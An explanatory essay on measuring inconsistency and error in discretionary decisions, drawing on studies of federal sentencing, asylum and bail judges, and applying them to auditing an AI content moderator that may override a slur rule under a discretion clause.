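A consistent mistake also spreads further when one model decides everything. If one of 100 human reviewers with equal workloads believes that quotation marks make any slur acceptable, that reviewer applies the belief to about 200 of the 20,000 matches. A model with the same belief would apply it to all 20,000, and users who noticed could put quotation marks around their insults. But a mistake with such a clear pattern is easier for an auditor to find, and the platform may be able to correct it with one change to the prompt.

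Having the moderator decide each post five times and follow the majority would reduce occasion noise, but if the moderator usually gets a post wrong, the majority will be wrong even more often. If the moderator leaves up a particular post 80 percent of the time, a majority vote will leave it up 94 percent of the time. That's an improvement if the post deserves an exception, but if it's an attack, the platform has paid for five decisions and is less likely to remove it.

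Using five different models would help only if they made different mistakes. In a larger test with 119 contracts, Arbel and Hoffman's six models were right 87 percent of the time, but all six missed the same five contracts. If each had an independent 13 percent chance of missing any contract, all six would miss the same one about once in 200,000. Each of the five hidden clauses reversed what such contracts usually provide, according to an exploratory check done with a model's help. Posts that deserve an override are also exceptions to what usually applies, so several models could easily all make the mistake of removing them.

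## Disparity between judges with the same powers

A platform can test its AI moderator by having it decide the same post again, but a court can't resentence a defendant just to see whether the sentence changes. Noise audits avoid this problem by giving judges invented cases, but judges may not take those as seriously as real ones. Legal scholars and economists have therefore looked for ways to compare judges using the real cases they decide.

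Studies of judges measure disparity, which means a difference in outcomes between decision-makers, or between groups of people, whatever its cause. US federal sentencing is a good place to study it because Congress and the Supreme Court narrowed judges' discretion and then widened it again within about twenty years.

### Comparing judges who never share a case

A judge whose prison sentences average six years may be harsher than a colleague whose sentences average three, or may just get more bank robbers. Many courts assign cases at random, which rules out the second explanation. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes clerks drawing judges' names from decks of cards shuffled in the dark or from envelopes in a spinning hopper. Over many cases, each judge gets about the same share of robbers, first offenders and everything else that might affect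 a sentence, including facts that nobody recorded. If one judge's sentences are still longer after hundreds of cases, the difference has something to do with the judge.

As in a noise audit, researchers don't need to know the right sentence for any case. They also don't need to decide which facts should matter, because all the judges receive roughly the same mix of facts.

Comparing reviewers requires a lot of cases. Suppose the hypothetical platform assigned its 20,000 monthly rule matches at random to 100 human reviewers, 200 each, and every reviewer had the same 5 percent chance of overriding the rule in each case. The average reviewer would make 10 overrides. By chance alone, however, the highest count would typically be about 18 and the lowest about 3, so override rates would range from about 1.5 to 9 percent even though the reviewers had the same tendency to override.

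Anderson and colleagues randomly reassigned real sentences to judges to see how much disparity chance alone would produce. No judge in the shuffled data was truly harsher than another, but the simplest measure of disparity was still 0.122, compared with 0.154 in the real data. They therefore relied on a statistical model that separates chance variation from lasting differences between judges.

### How much discretion federal judges have had

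Before November 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence within the wide limits set by statute, and higher courts rarely reviewed the choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge, called this power "terrifying and intolerable" in a society that claims to follow the rule of law. Congress responded in 1984 by creating the US Sentencing Commission to write guidelines.

The guidelines are essentially a large table. The judge rates the seriousness of the crime on a scale of 43 levels, adjusting for facts such as the use of a gun, and puts the defendant in one of six categories based on criminal record. Each of the 258 combinations has a range of sentences, and the top of the range exceeds the bottom by only 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

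Judges could leave the range only by making a "departure". This was much like overriding a rule under a discretion clause, since the judge calculated the normal result and then set it aside. A judge could depart when the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had helped to prosecute others, or when the case had a feature that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Commission expected the second ground to be rare, but by the mid-1990s judges were using it in 10 to 12 percent of cases. They departed because a defendant had helped prosecutors in nearly 20 percent.

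In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they made sentences depend on facts found by a judge. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory. Judges still had to calculate the guideline range, but they could sentence outside it after considering the purposes of punishment and the circumstances of the case. Two decisions in 2007 gave judges more discretion. *Gall* required appeal courts to defer to judges who sentence outside the range, and *Kimbrough* allowed judges to do so because they disagree with the policy behind it.

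The Commission removed most departures from its manual on 1 November 2025. This changed the procedure more than judges' powers. After *Booker*, judges could already sentence outside the range without finding a ground for departure in the manual. This is called a variance. Judges may still grant one, including for reasons the manual used to list as grounds for departure. They must still calculate the range first, and mandatory minimum sentences still apply unless there is an exception. The manual keeps the provision for defendants who help prosecutors.

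### Disparity before and after the guidelines

Anderson and colleagues studied 77,201 cases filed between 1981 and 1993 in 26 court offices. They interviewed clerks about how the courts assigned cases and tested whether each judge in an office had a similar mix of offences. They excluded offices that failed the test or had too few judges, which left 27 percent of all federal cases from the period.

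In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences generally became longer.

*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999), a second before-and-after study, also found that disparity between judges fell. The identity of the judge accounted for 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95. Both shares are small because most variation comes from differences between crimes and between criminals. Even so, sentences could still differ by several months depending on the judge.

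It's less certain that the guidelines caused the fall. In 1986, Congress introduced severe mandatory minimums for drug crimes, which also limited what judges could do. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 weren't sentenced under the guidelines, because the crimes predated them or courts were still hearing challenges to the new system. When Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance.

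The figures also cover announced sentences, not time served. Before 1987, parole officials used their own table to decide when most prisoners left, and they may have evened out some of the differences between judges. The guidelines system abolished parole, so the gap in time served may have narrowed by less than the gap in announced sentences.

### Disparity after Booker

*Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) summarises an early study of sentencing after *Booker*, which Ryan Scott published in 2010 using 2,262 cases decided by ten judges in Boston. Scott found that the judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average difference between lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years. Although all the judges had gained the same power to depart from the guidelines, some went below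 the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16 percent of cases, while others did so much more often, one of them in 53 percent of cases.

Ten judges in one city can't represent the country, and Yang, whose own study is national, found that disparity grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse. The Sentencing Commission's public data leave out the judge's name, so she matched the cases to other records using details such as the offence, the month and the length of the sentence. She kept only the courthouses where cases appeared to be randomly assigned to judges, which left 270,334 cases from 2000 to 2009.

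Yang's main measure is how much a judge one standard deviation harsher than average adds to a sentence. Such a judge added 2.6 months before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 decisions. About one judge in six is at least that harsh if judges' severity follows a bell curve.

| Study | Measure | Period with less discretion | Period with more discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Gap between two typical judges | 3.9 months (1988–93) | 4.9 months (1986–87) |
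| Yang | Effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher than average | 2.6 months (before *Booker*) | 5.3 months (after the 2007 decisions) |

The two measures differ. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, two randomly chosen judges differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, so Yang's figures correspond to average gaps between two judges of roughly 2.9 and 6.0 months. The studies also use different courts and methods, so they aren't a sound basis for concluding that disparity was worse after *Booker* than before the guidelines. Within each study, however, judges differed more when they had more discretion.

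More disparity doesn't automatically mean worse sentencing. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, says that differences between judges are not by themselves unwarranted, because judges need discretion to consider everything about a case. Differences between cases justify different sentences, but they don't explain why judges with similar caseloads have different averages, since each judge should see about as many defendants who deserve leniency. The averages could also differ because some judges use their discretion well and others don't use it at all, in which case disparity would rise even though some sentences had improved.

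### Prosecutors, pleas and unequal caseloads

Courts don't always assign cases at random. Semi-retired judges can choose which kinds of case they take, and some courts send particular cases to particular judges. Yang tested whether judges in the same courthouse had defendants of similar age, sex, race, education and number of dependents, and dropped courthouses where they didn't. This check is sensible, but it can't detect differences in facts missing from the data, such as how badly a victim was hurt.

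Plea bargaining can also hide departures. The prosecution and defence often agree on the facts that determine the guideline range, such as the quantity of drugs, or even on the range itself. Anderson and colleagues point out that a judge who accepts the agreement makes no formal departure, although the result may not follow the guidelines faithfully. On a platform, the equivalent would be a silent override hidden in the description of the case.

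The most serious objection is that prosecutors also have discretion and can react to the judge they get. In the published version of the study, which covers almost 400,000 defendants, Yang (2014) finds that prosecutors appear to seek mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the sentencing judge. Even if a court assigns cases at random, the cases may therefore no longer be alike when the judges decide them. Some of the apparent difference between judges would then come from prosecutors' attempts to work around particular judges.

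Limiting judges' discretion may also give other people more. Under binding guidelines, the charge and the agreed facts largely determined the sentence, so prosecutors had more influence over it. Their practices varied widely. In 1994, defendants received shorter sentences for helping prosecutors in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (2013) criticises studies that compare only defendants with the same guideline range, because charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding help determine that range, and the comparison leaves out any unfairness at those stages.

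A platform has similar earlier stages, such as the classifier that removes some posts before the moderator sees them. If the platform deletes the discretion clause because overrides were inconsistent, but lets each regional team set its own classifier threshold, it may only have moved the inconsistency to a stage the auditor isn't checking.

### What two override rates can tell an auditor

Even with perfect random assignment and unlimited cases, comparing two judges' overall rates can't show which cases they would have decided differently. It only limits how many such cases there could be, which leaves a large amount unknown. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* shows exactly how much.

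Suppose two reviewers get similar random shares of posts, and one overrides the slur rule in 3 percent of matches while the other does so in 9 percent. If both had decided the same 100 matching posts, the first would have left up 3 and the second 9. They would disagree about every post that only one of them left up, so the number of disagreements would depend on how many of the 3 were also among the 9.

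| | As much overlap as possible | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the post up | 3 | 0 |
| Only the first leaves it up | 0 | 3 |
| Only the second leaves it up | 6 | 9 |
| Both remove it | 91 | 88 |
| **Posts they disagree about** | **6** | **12** |

The same reasoning works for any two rates. Let *p* and *q* be the reviewers' override rates and *c* the share of posts that both would leave up. The first reviewer alone leaves up *p* − *c* and the second alone *q* − *c*, so

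disagreement = (*p* − *c*) + (*q* − *c*) = *p* + *q* − 2*c*

The overlap *c* can't be larger than the smaller of the two rates. Putting in that value gives the minimum disagreement, which is the difference between the rates. If the rates add up to no more than 100 percent, as override rates nearly always will, the overlap can be zero and the maximum disagreement is their sum:

|*p* − *q*| ≤ disagreement ≤ *p* + *q*

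For rates of 3 and 9 percent, this gives 6 and 12 percent.

Suppose two reviewers each override a written rule for 5 percent of the posts that match it. They might disagree about none of these posts, if they leave up the same ones, or about as many as 10 percent, if they leave up entirely different ones. An auditor who saw only the two override rates would find no disparity in either case.

Disagreement is lowest when the reviewers would rank posts in the same order and differ only about where to draw the line. The more lenient one then leaves up everything the stricter one does, and more. This may be roughly true of a narrow group of cases, but rarely exactly true. Fischman tested the bounds on two Supreme Court justices, who vote on the same cases, so their actual disagreement is known. Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time in 2000–2009 and Ruth Bader Ginsburg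 62 percent. From those rates alone, they could have disagreed in 33 to 91 percent of cases, and they actually disagreed in 41 percent.

Splitting the cases into groups can narrow the bounds on disagreement. Suppose half of the posts that match the slur rule are quotations in news reports and half are jokes among friends. The first reviewer leaves up 9 percent of the quotations and 1 percent of the jokes, and the second leaves up 1 percent of the quotations and 9 percent of the jokes. Both leave up 5 percent overall, so the auditor could not rule out from the overall rates alone that they agree on every post. With the rates for each group, the auditor can tell that they disagree about at least 8 percent of the posts.

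### Asylum claims in New York

Immigration judges in the United States decide asylum claims without a table of ranges to start from. They have to judge whether an applicant has a "well-founded fear of persecution", which is a standard rather than a rule, and often whether the applicant is telling the truth. The 2007 study *Refugee Roulette* found large disparities in their decisions.

Fischman applied his bounds to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants that the New York Immigration Court decided in 2003. He left out people who first asked for asylum during deportation proceedings, because many of them were in detention and the court may not have assigned their cases at random.

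Among judges who decided at least 50 of the claims, one decided in the applicant's favour 2 percent of the time and another 89 percent. The others were spread fairly evenly between them, so a couple of eccentric judges can't explain the pattern. Two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about a randomly chosen claim between 28.8 and 51.7 percent of the time. Allowing for sampling error lowers the bottom of that range to 26.6 percent.

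Disagreement on this scale also implies a minimum error rate. If every claim has one right answer, there is a right overall success rate, even if nobody knows it. If that rate were 45 percent, for example, the judge at 89 percent must have wrongly accepted at least 44 percent of claims, and the judge at 2 percent must have wrongly rejected at least 43 percent. Fischman calculated that, whatever the right rate is, at least 20 percent of all the decisions must have been wrong.

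This conclusion assumes that every claim has one right answer. If the law allows either result in 20 percent of claims, at least 10 percent of decisions must still be wrong. For no judge to have made a mistake, the law would have to allow either result in at least 84 percent of claims, and so determine the result in only 16 percent or fewer.

These disparities seem far larger than those in sentencing, but percentages of claims granted are hard to compare with months in prison. The loose legal standard may not be the only cause. Judges who interpret "well-founded fear" the same way could still disagree about which claimants to believe. A moderator deciding whether a post sincerely reports abuse faces the same difficulty, and a more precise discretion clause would only partly remove it.

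### Houston's bail magistrates

If two reviewers override at different rates, an auditor will want to know how each of them decides. They may weigh every post individually, or each may follow a private rule, such as always sparing quotations. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in the decisions of magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston.

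Until 2019, these magistrates mostly followed a fixed schedule of bail amounts. A court settlement then gave them discretion over the more serious minor crimes. They hear from both sides and decide whether to release the defendant on a promise to return, called a personal bond, or to require a payment first. Manchanda and colleagues fitted small decision trees, short sequences of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has earlier warrants, to 22,361 of these decisions by 21 magistrates. For 17 of the 21, a small tree reproduced at least 85 percent of decisions.

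That result is weaker than it sounds, because Manchanda and colleagues first removed about 18 percent of the cases, which none of the best trees for the magistrate concerned could predict. Removing them was bound to raise accuracy on the rest. The best tree for the magistrate they call Judge 4 was right in 66 percent of cases before this step, and a tree fitted afterwards was right in 92 percent.

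The removed cases may be the most interesting ones for studying overrides. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of them and found either errors in the data or facts that the magistrate knew but the database lacked. For instance, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, but one had injured his wife much more seriously. The magistrates explained these decisions by the details of the case, which discretion is meant to take into account. A moderator's overrides may likewise look arbitrary in a log that records only the rule and the listed word.

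The trees for different magistrates often differed greatly. According to the trees, Judges 4 and 9 would disagree in 94 percent of cases in which the defendant was 24 or younger. This figure compares models of the two magistrates, not decisions they both made, but it can help an auditor choose what to check. A platform could search for similar patterns in its reviewers' overrides, then have the reviewers who seem to disagree decide the same few dozen posts of that kind.

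Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate decided them the same way 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 percent of the time. They call 55 percent close to random guessing, which is doubtful because the magistrates granted personal bonds in only 17.5 percent of cases. Two magistrates who each granted bonds at random at that rate would agree 0.175² + 0.825² = 71 percent of the time. Agreement can be lower if magistrates' rates differ a lot, but then the chance level varies from pair to pair and isn't simply 50 percent.

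The magistrates' caseloads also differed slightly. A program that predicted the magistrate from the facts of a case was right 12.7 percent of the time, compared with the 4.8 percent expected by chance with 21 magistrates. Some of the disagreement between magistrates may therefore come from differences between cases that the matching missed. The study provides reasonable evidence that many magistrates have stable habits and that these habits differ, but its agreement figures are a weak guide to how much they differ.

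If a reviewer's discretionary decisions follow a simple rule, the platform can add that rule to its written exceptions if it is good, or tell the reviewer to stop using it if it is bad.

### When one model replaces the judges

An auditor can avoid most of these difficulties when the moderator is a language model. When the hypothetical platform replayed its 20,000 rule matches, the override rate was 5 percent both times. From those rates alone, Fischman's bounds would allow disagreement on 0 to 10 percent of the posts. In the replay, the moderator decided 800 posts differently, or 4 percent. The auditor didn't need random assignment, because both runs covered the same posts.

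Random assignment is still useful for learning how people react. To find out whether a new discretion clause leads users to post more disguised insults, the platform could apply the clause to a randomly chosen half of its communities and compare what members post there with what members post in the other half. Replaying old posts wouldn't show this, because users wrote them before the clause existed.

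Using one model for every post also removes the disparity between reviewers, which is fairer because whether a post stays up no longer depends on who was on duty. But that disparity was evidence of mistakes. In New York, the differences between judges' rates were enough to show that many asylum decisions were wrong, if each claim had one right answer. With a single model, there are no separate reviewers' rates to compare.

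Replay gives the auditor only part of this evidence. If every post has one right answer, one of the two decisions must be wrong on each of the 800 posts where the runs disagreed, so at least 800 of the 40,000 decisions, or 2 percent, are mistakes. If the platform made the moderator always repeat its decisions, this minimum would fall to zero, however many mistakes remained. To find those mistakes, the auditor would need decisions from somebody who doesn't tend to make the same ones.

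## Whether an override was right

Reviewers at the hypothetical platform would have removed 380 of the 1,000 posts that its moderator left up under the discretion clause. The moderator was wrong about those 380 only if the reviewers were right, and the reviewers may have been tired or followed a habit that isn't in the policy. An auditor therefore needs to choose among three standards for what makes an override right.

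| Standard | An override is right if | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A trusted person would have made it too | Human decisions on the same posts |
| Defensibility | A valid argument from the written policy supports it | The policy, including any discretion clause |
| Results | It turns out better than following the rule | Evidence of what happened, and of what would have happened otherwise |

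The same override can be right by one standard and wrong by another. Leaving up the post about the woman on the bus fails the test of agreement if a hurried reviewer would remove it as soon as he saw the slur. It passes the test of defensibility because removing the post would defeat the purpose of the slur rule, and the clause allows an override in that case. But if strangers then fill the replies with the same slur and the mother reads them, removal might have been better for her.

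### Grading a decision against the rules

Platforms mostly judge a model's decisions by how often they match those of human moderators. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) argues that this is a mistake wherever the rules allow more than one decision, because the model is scored down for a valid decision whenever a human moderator chose a different valid one. O'Herlihy and Català work at Reddit, where thousands of communities add their own rules to the company's.

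Their alternative uses an audit model, a language model that checks decisions instead of making them. It receives the post, the rules of Reddit and of the community, the community's precedents, and a proposed decision to remove or approve the post. It then fills in a form in a fixed order:

1. It writes out the argument from the rules to the proposed decision.
2. It cites the rule that the argument relies on.
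3. It rates the weight of the precedents as high, medium or low.
4. It answers whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.
5. It grades the proposed decision.

A decision is *robustly defensible* if a rule directly and unambiguously authorises it, and *plausibly defensible* if the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it. It is *indefensible* if no rule authorises it, if the post actually complies with the cited rule, or if the argument for it depends on ideas that the rules don't contain. The audit model has to cite a rule before it grades so that it can't choose a grade first and then find a rule to justify it.

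Two measures summarise the forms:

Defensibility Index = robustly or plausibly defensible decisions / all decisions

Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

O'Herlihy and Català suggest letting software act alone only in communities where the Defensibility Index is at least 90 percent and the Ambiguity Index is at most 15 percent. They tested the method on more than 193,000 past cases, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the audit model. Reddit had not deployed it, and no decision in the study affected a live post.

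| | Random sample | Sample with extra contested cases |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions audited | 26,902 | 19,899 |
| Agreement with moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

O'Herlihy and Català treat the gap between the second and third rows as their central result, but it is partly an effect of how F1 works. F1 is a score for agreement about removals:

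F1 = 2 × posts that both removed / (the model's removals + the moderators' removals)

Suppose moderators remove 100 posts out of 1,000 and a model also removes 100, but only 45 are the same. F1 is 90 / 200, or 45 percent. The model and the moderators still made the same decision on 890 of the 1,000 posts, because they both approved 845. The Defensibility Index counts all those easy approvals, which F1 leaves out. For the contested sample, the paper reports 6,760 disagreements among the 19,899 decisions, so plain agreement is 66 percent. Using plain agreement instead of F1 reduces the gap to the Defensibility Index from 33 percentage points to 21.

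The last row of the table is better evidence. A false negative is a post that moderators removed and the model approved, and the audit model graded about four in five of those approvals defensible. Some of the moderators were probably enforcing unwritten norms. Removing a post that no written rule forbids is a silent override, so what looked like the model's mistakes may include many human overrides. The number is unknown because the study groups these cases with those in which the rules were simply ambiguous. The study also found that in about 6 percent of cases the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the audit model graded indefensible, and a test of agreement would have counted all of those decisions as correct.

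### More detailed rules, less ambiguity

Ambiguity depends heavily on how much of the rules the audit model sees. The community r/AskReddit publishes its rules in three versions: titles alone, titles with short descriptions, and a full text with exceptions and worked examples. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions against each version.

| Rules given to the audit model | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
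|---|---|---|
| Titles | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text | 98.1% | 7.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the short descriptions, and nearly all of it was in removals, whose ambiguity fell from 32.0 to 10.2 percent. A removal needs a rule that authorises it, and a title such as "No questions seeking professional advice" may not be clear enough to do that. An approval is easier to defend because it only requires that the post break no rule. An override that leaves a post up can't be defended this way, because the post does break a rule.

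The two indexes together can also help a platform identify what to fix. Of 270 communities with at least 25 audited decisions, 40 had an average Defensibility Index of 67.7 percent, so many of the model's decisions there had no basis in the rules. Another 65 averaged 92.2 percent but had an Ambiguity Index of 23.0 percent. Retraining the model would do little for those communities because their rules are too ambiguous.

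### How reliable the grades are

A model's grade is only another opinion unless it matches what careful people think. In the study's human check, 121 people rated 30 cases, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the audit model's. That is fairly good agreement about which cases are easier to defend. But 30 cases are too few to show whether the model's grades match people's ratings for a particular kind of post, such as a quoted slur.

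The grades can also change between runs. O'Herlihy and Català had the audit model grade 100 cases 1,000 times each, with half of the cases chosen because their grades had been unstable before. In 44 of the 100 cases, the model graded the decision indefensible in more than 10 but fewer than 90 percent of runs. An auditor who grades a borderline override only once may therefore pass or fail it by chance.

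The Ambiguity Index has a smaller problem. It is supposed to find cases in which the rules support either decision, but it also counts cases in which the rules support the opposite decision only because the proposed one was wrong. When O'Herlihy and Català regraded the random sample, the audit model graded the opposite decision defensible for 86 to 90 percent of the decisions it had graded indefensible. These made up roughly three in ten of the decisions counted as ambiguous. An auditor who wants to measure ambiguity in the rules should exclude them.

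### One slur, three versions of the clause

This method is hard to apply to overrides, because the audit model checks whether the text of the rules supports a decision, and an override departs from that text. The result depends almost entirely on what the discretion clause says.

Suppose the audit model receives the post about the bus, the rule that no post may contain a listed slur, and the proposed decision to leave the post up, but the platform has left the discretion clause out of the rules. Citing the slur rule, the audit model classifies removal as defensible and leaving the post up as indefensible. It will do the same for each of the 1,000 overrides, however sensible. The platform might not notice, because the other 19,000 decisions are defensible removals, which puts the Defensibility Index at 95 percent, well above Reddit's target. The index for the overrides alone is zero, so the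 auditor has to calculate it separately.

Suppose the rules include an open-ended clause: "The moderator may leave up any post when it thinks best." The audit model can cite this clause for the post about the bus and grade the decision robustly defensible. It can also cite the clause to defend leaving up "Someone called my neighbour a [slur] today, and honestly, about time." Every override passes, and so does every removal, because the clause permits leaving posts up but doesn't require it, and the slur rule still authorises removal. The Defensibility Index and the Ambiguity Index are both 100 percent, and neither gives any information about the moderator.

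A clause with narrower conditions gives the audit model something to check:

*The moderator may leave up a post that contains a listed slur if the author is repeating someone else's words, does not endorse them, and is reporting or discussing abuse.*

| Post left up | No clause | Open-ended clause | Narrow clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother on the bus | Indefensible | Robustly defensible | Robustly defensible |
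| "My brother got called a [slur] at work again. He just laughed." | Indefensible | Robustly defensible | Plausibly defensible |
| The neighbour, "about time" | Indefensible | Robustly defensible | Indefensible |

The neighbour post fails the narrow clause because its author endorses the insult. The post about the brother is harder to judge, since its author may be reporting abuse or passing on a joke, and two careful people could read it differently. The platform's actual clause, which permits an override if removal would "plainly defeat the rule's purpose", is stricter than the open-ended clause but looser than the narrow one. With a sentence stating the rule's purpose, it would probably rule out an override for the neighbour post too, but it leaves more posts to the audit model's own judgment than the narrow clause does.

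Even under the narrow clause, removing the post about the bus is defensible, because "may" gave the moderator permission to leave it up but no duty to. This audit can therefore find exceptions the moderator shouldn't have made, but not those it should have made and didn't. If the clause said "should", the removal would be indefensible. The clause would then work much like a written exception, which is reasonable for posts as clear as this one. The platform could use "should" for such posts and keep "may" for cases its policy writers can't describe in advance.

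The audit without the clause is still useful if the auditor also runs the audit with the clause, much as O'Herlihy and Català checked the same decisions against three versions of one community's rules. For each post the moderator left up, the two grades mean the following.

| Without the clause | With the clause | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible | Defensible | The post broke no rule, or the rule was ambiguous |
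| Indefensible | Defensible | An override that the clause permits |
| Indefensible | Indefensible | A mistake, or an override that the clause doesn't permit |

The auditor can do this for posts logged as "no violation" as well as for recorded overrides. If any of the "no violation" posts contain listed slurs, those decisions would be found indefensible without the clause, so the auditor would know which posts to look at.

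Passing such an audit means only that the moderator stayed within its permission. A narrow clause can permit a bad exception or forbid a good one, and the audit model would apply it in either case.

### What a moderator does when its aims conflict

A discretion clause often gives a moderator several considerations to weigh, as Meta's newsworthiness allowance does. The moderator can then defend almost any decision by citing whichever one supports it. An auditor can still learn which considerations tend to outweigh the others.

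Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, developed measures for this while studying how developers train chatbots. Developers show an annotator, who may be a person or a model, two responses to the same request and ask which is better. Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "reject cruelty" and "protect free speech", and asked which response each principle favoured, if either. There are three possibilities for each pair of responses:

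- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- *Conflict*: some principles favour one response and some the other. "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful, for example, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle of referring people to experts.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response.

An annotator needs discretion only in conflict and indifference. Buyl and colleagues therefore call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus:

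arbitrariness = choices against a consensus / all choices made where there was a consensus

For conflicts, they count how often the annotator sides with one principle over another, which they call supremacy. They then combine these counts into a single priority score for each principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. If two principles have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the first one wins a conflict between them is

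chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 1.1 gives 75 percent. They also measure how differently two annotators rank the principles, from 0 percent for the same order to 100 percent for the reverse order.

They applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. Only 15 to 20 percent of the pairs involved a conflict.

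| Annotator | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, Peking data | Difference from human ranking, Anthropic data | Difference from human ranking, Peking data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama 3 | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

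In Anthropic's data, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom, which is unsurprising because this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm.

Reward models, which are trained to predict which response people will prefer, learned people's priorities fairly well from this data. But when Buyl and colleagues used a reward model to train Llama 3, the resulting chatbot went against the consensus in 67 percent of Anthropic's pairs, about as often as before the training. A platform that trains a moderator on its reviewers' decisions can't assume that the moderator will adopt their priorities.

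The figures for arbitrariness have a serious weakness, which Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. They used GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured, so GPT-4o's own score of less than 1 percent mostly shows that it agrees with itself. People went against the consensus in 28.9 percent of cases. Some may have chosen carelessly, but GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle required, since deciding whether a response is cruel takes discretion too. A "consensus" may also consist of a single principle while the other 20 favour neither response, and a person may have had a good reason that none of the 21 principles covered.

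The method applies to moderation better than these numbers do. An auditor can treat "leave up" and "remove" as the two responses and the considerations in the discretion clause as the principles. People who haven't seen the moderator's decision should judge separately which response each consideration favours. Suppose they find 200 posts where letting people report abuse favours leaving the post up, but protecting the people the slur refers to favours removing it. If the moderator leaves up 150 of them, it puts reporting ahead of protection 75 percent of the time. The platform can ask its policy writers whether that is what they wanted.

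The same count could partly show how much weight each factor carries in Meta's newsworthiness allowance, a question Meta declined to answer. An outsider would need the requests that Meta refused as well as those it granted. When there are only a few considerations, the auditor should compare percentages rather than rankings, which are too crude. Three considerations make only three pairs, and a moderator that favors reporting 51 percent of the time gets the same ranking as one that favors it 99 percent of the time.

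### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

Auditors can tell whether an override did any good only by looking at what happened afterwards, not from human labels or written rules. Economists have done this for bail judges and hiring managers, who overrule a statistical recommendation instead of a written rule.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, then recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

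The only legal aim of bail judges in this city is to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because comparing judges' misconduct rates directly would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80 with the lowest risk scores had gone free.

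That comparison is incomplete because some of those 80 were in jail, where they could neither miss a court date nor be arrested on the street. Cases are assigned at random, so all the judges get similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, and their results help indicate how the people whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. Where no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent.

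By this measure, overruling the algorithm raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released, so the judges were detaining people who were, on average, less risky than those they let go. Releasing everybody would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free to commit it.

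The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, so their override rates would not have identified them. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm didn't consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Human moderators might react similarly to a post that recently embarrassed the platform.

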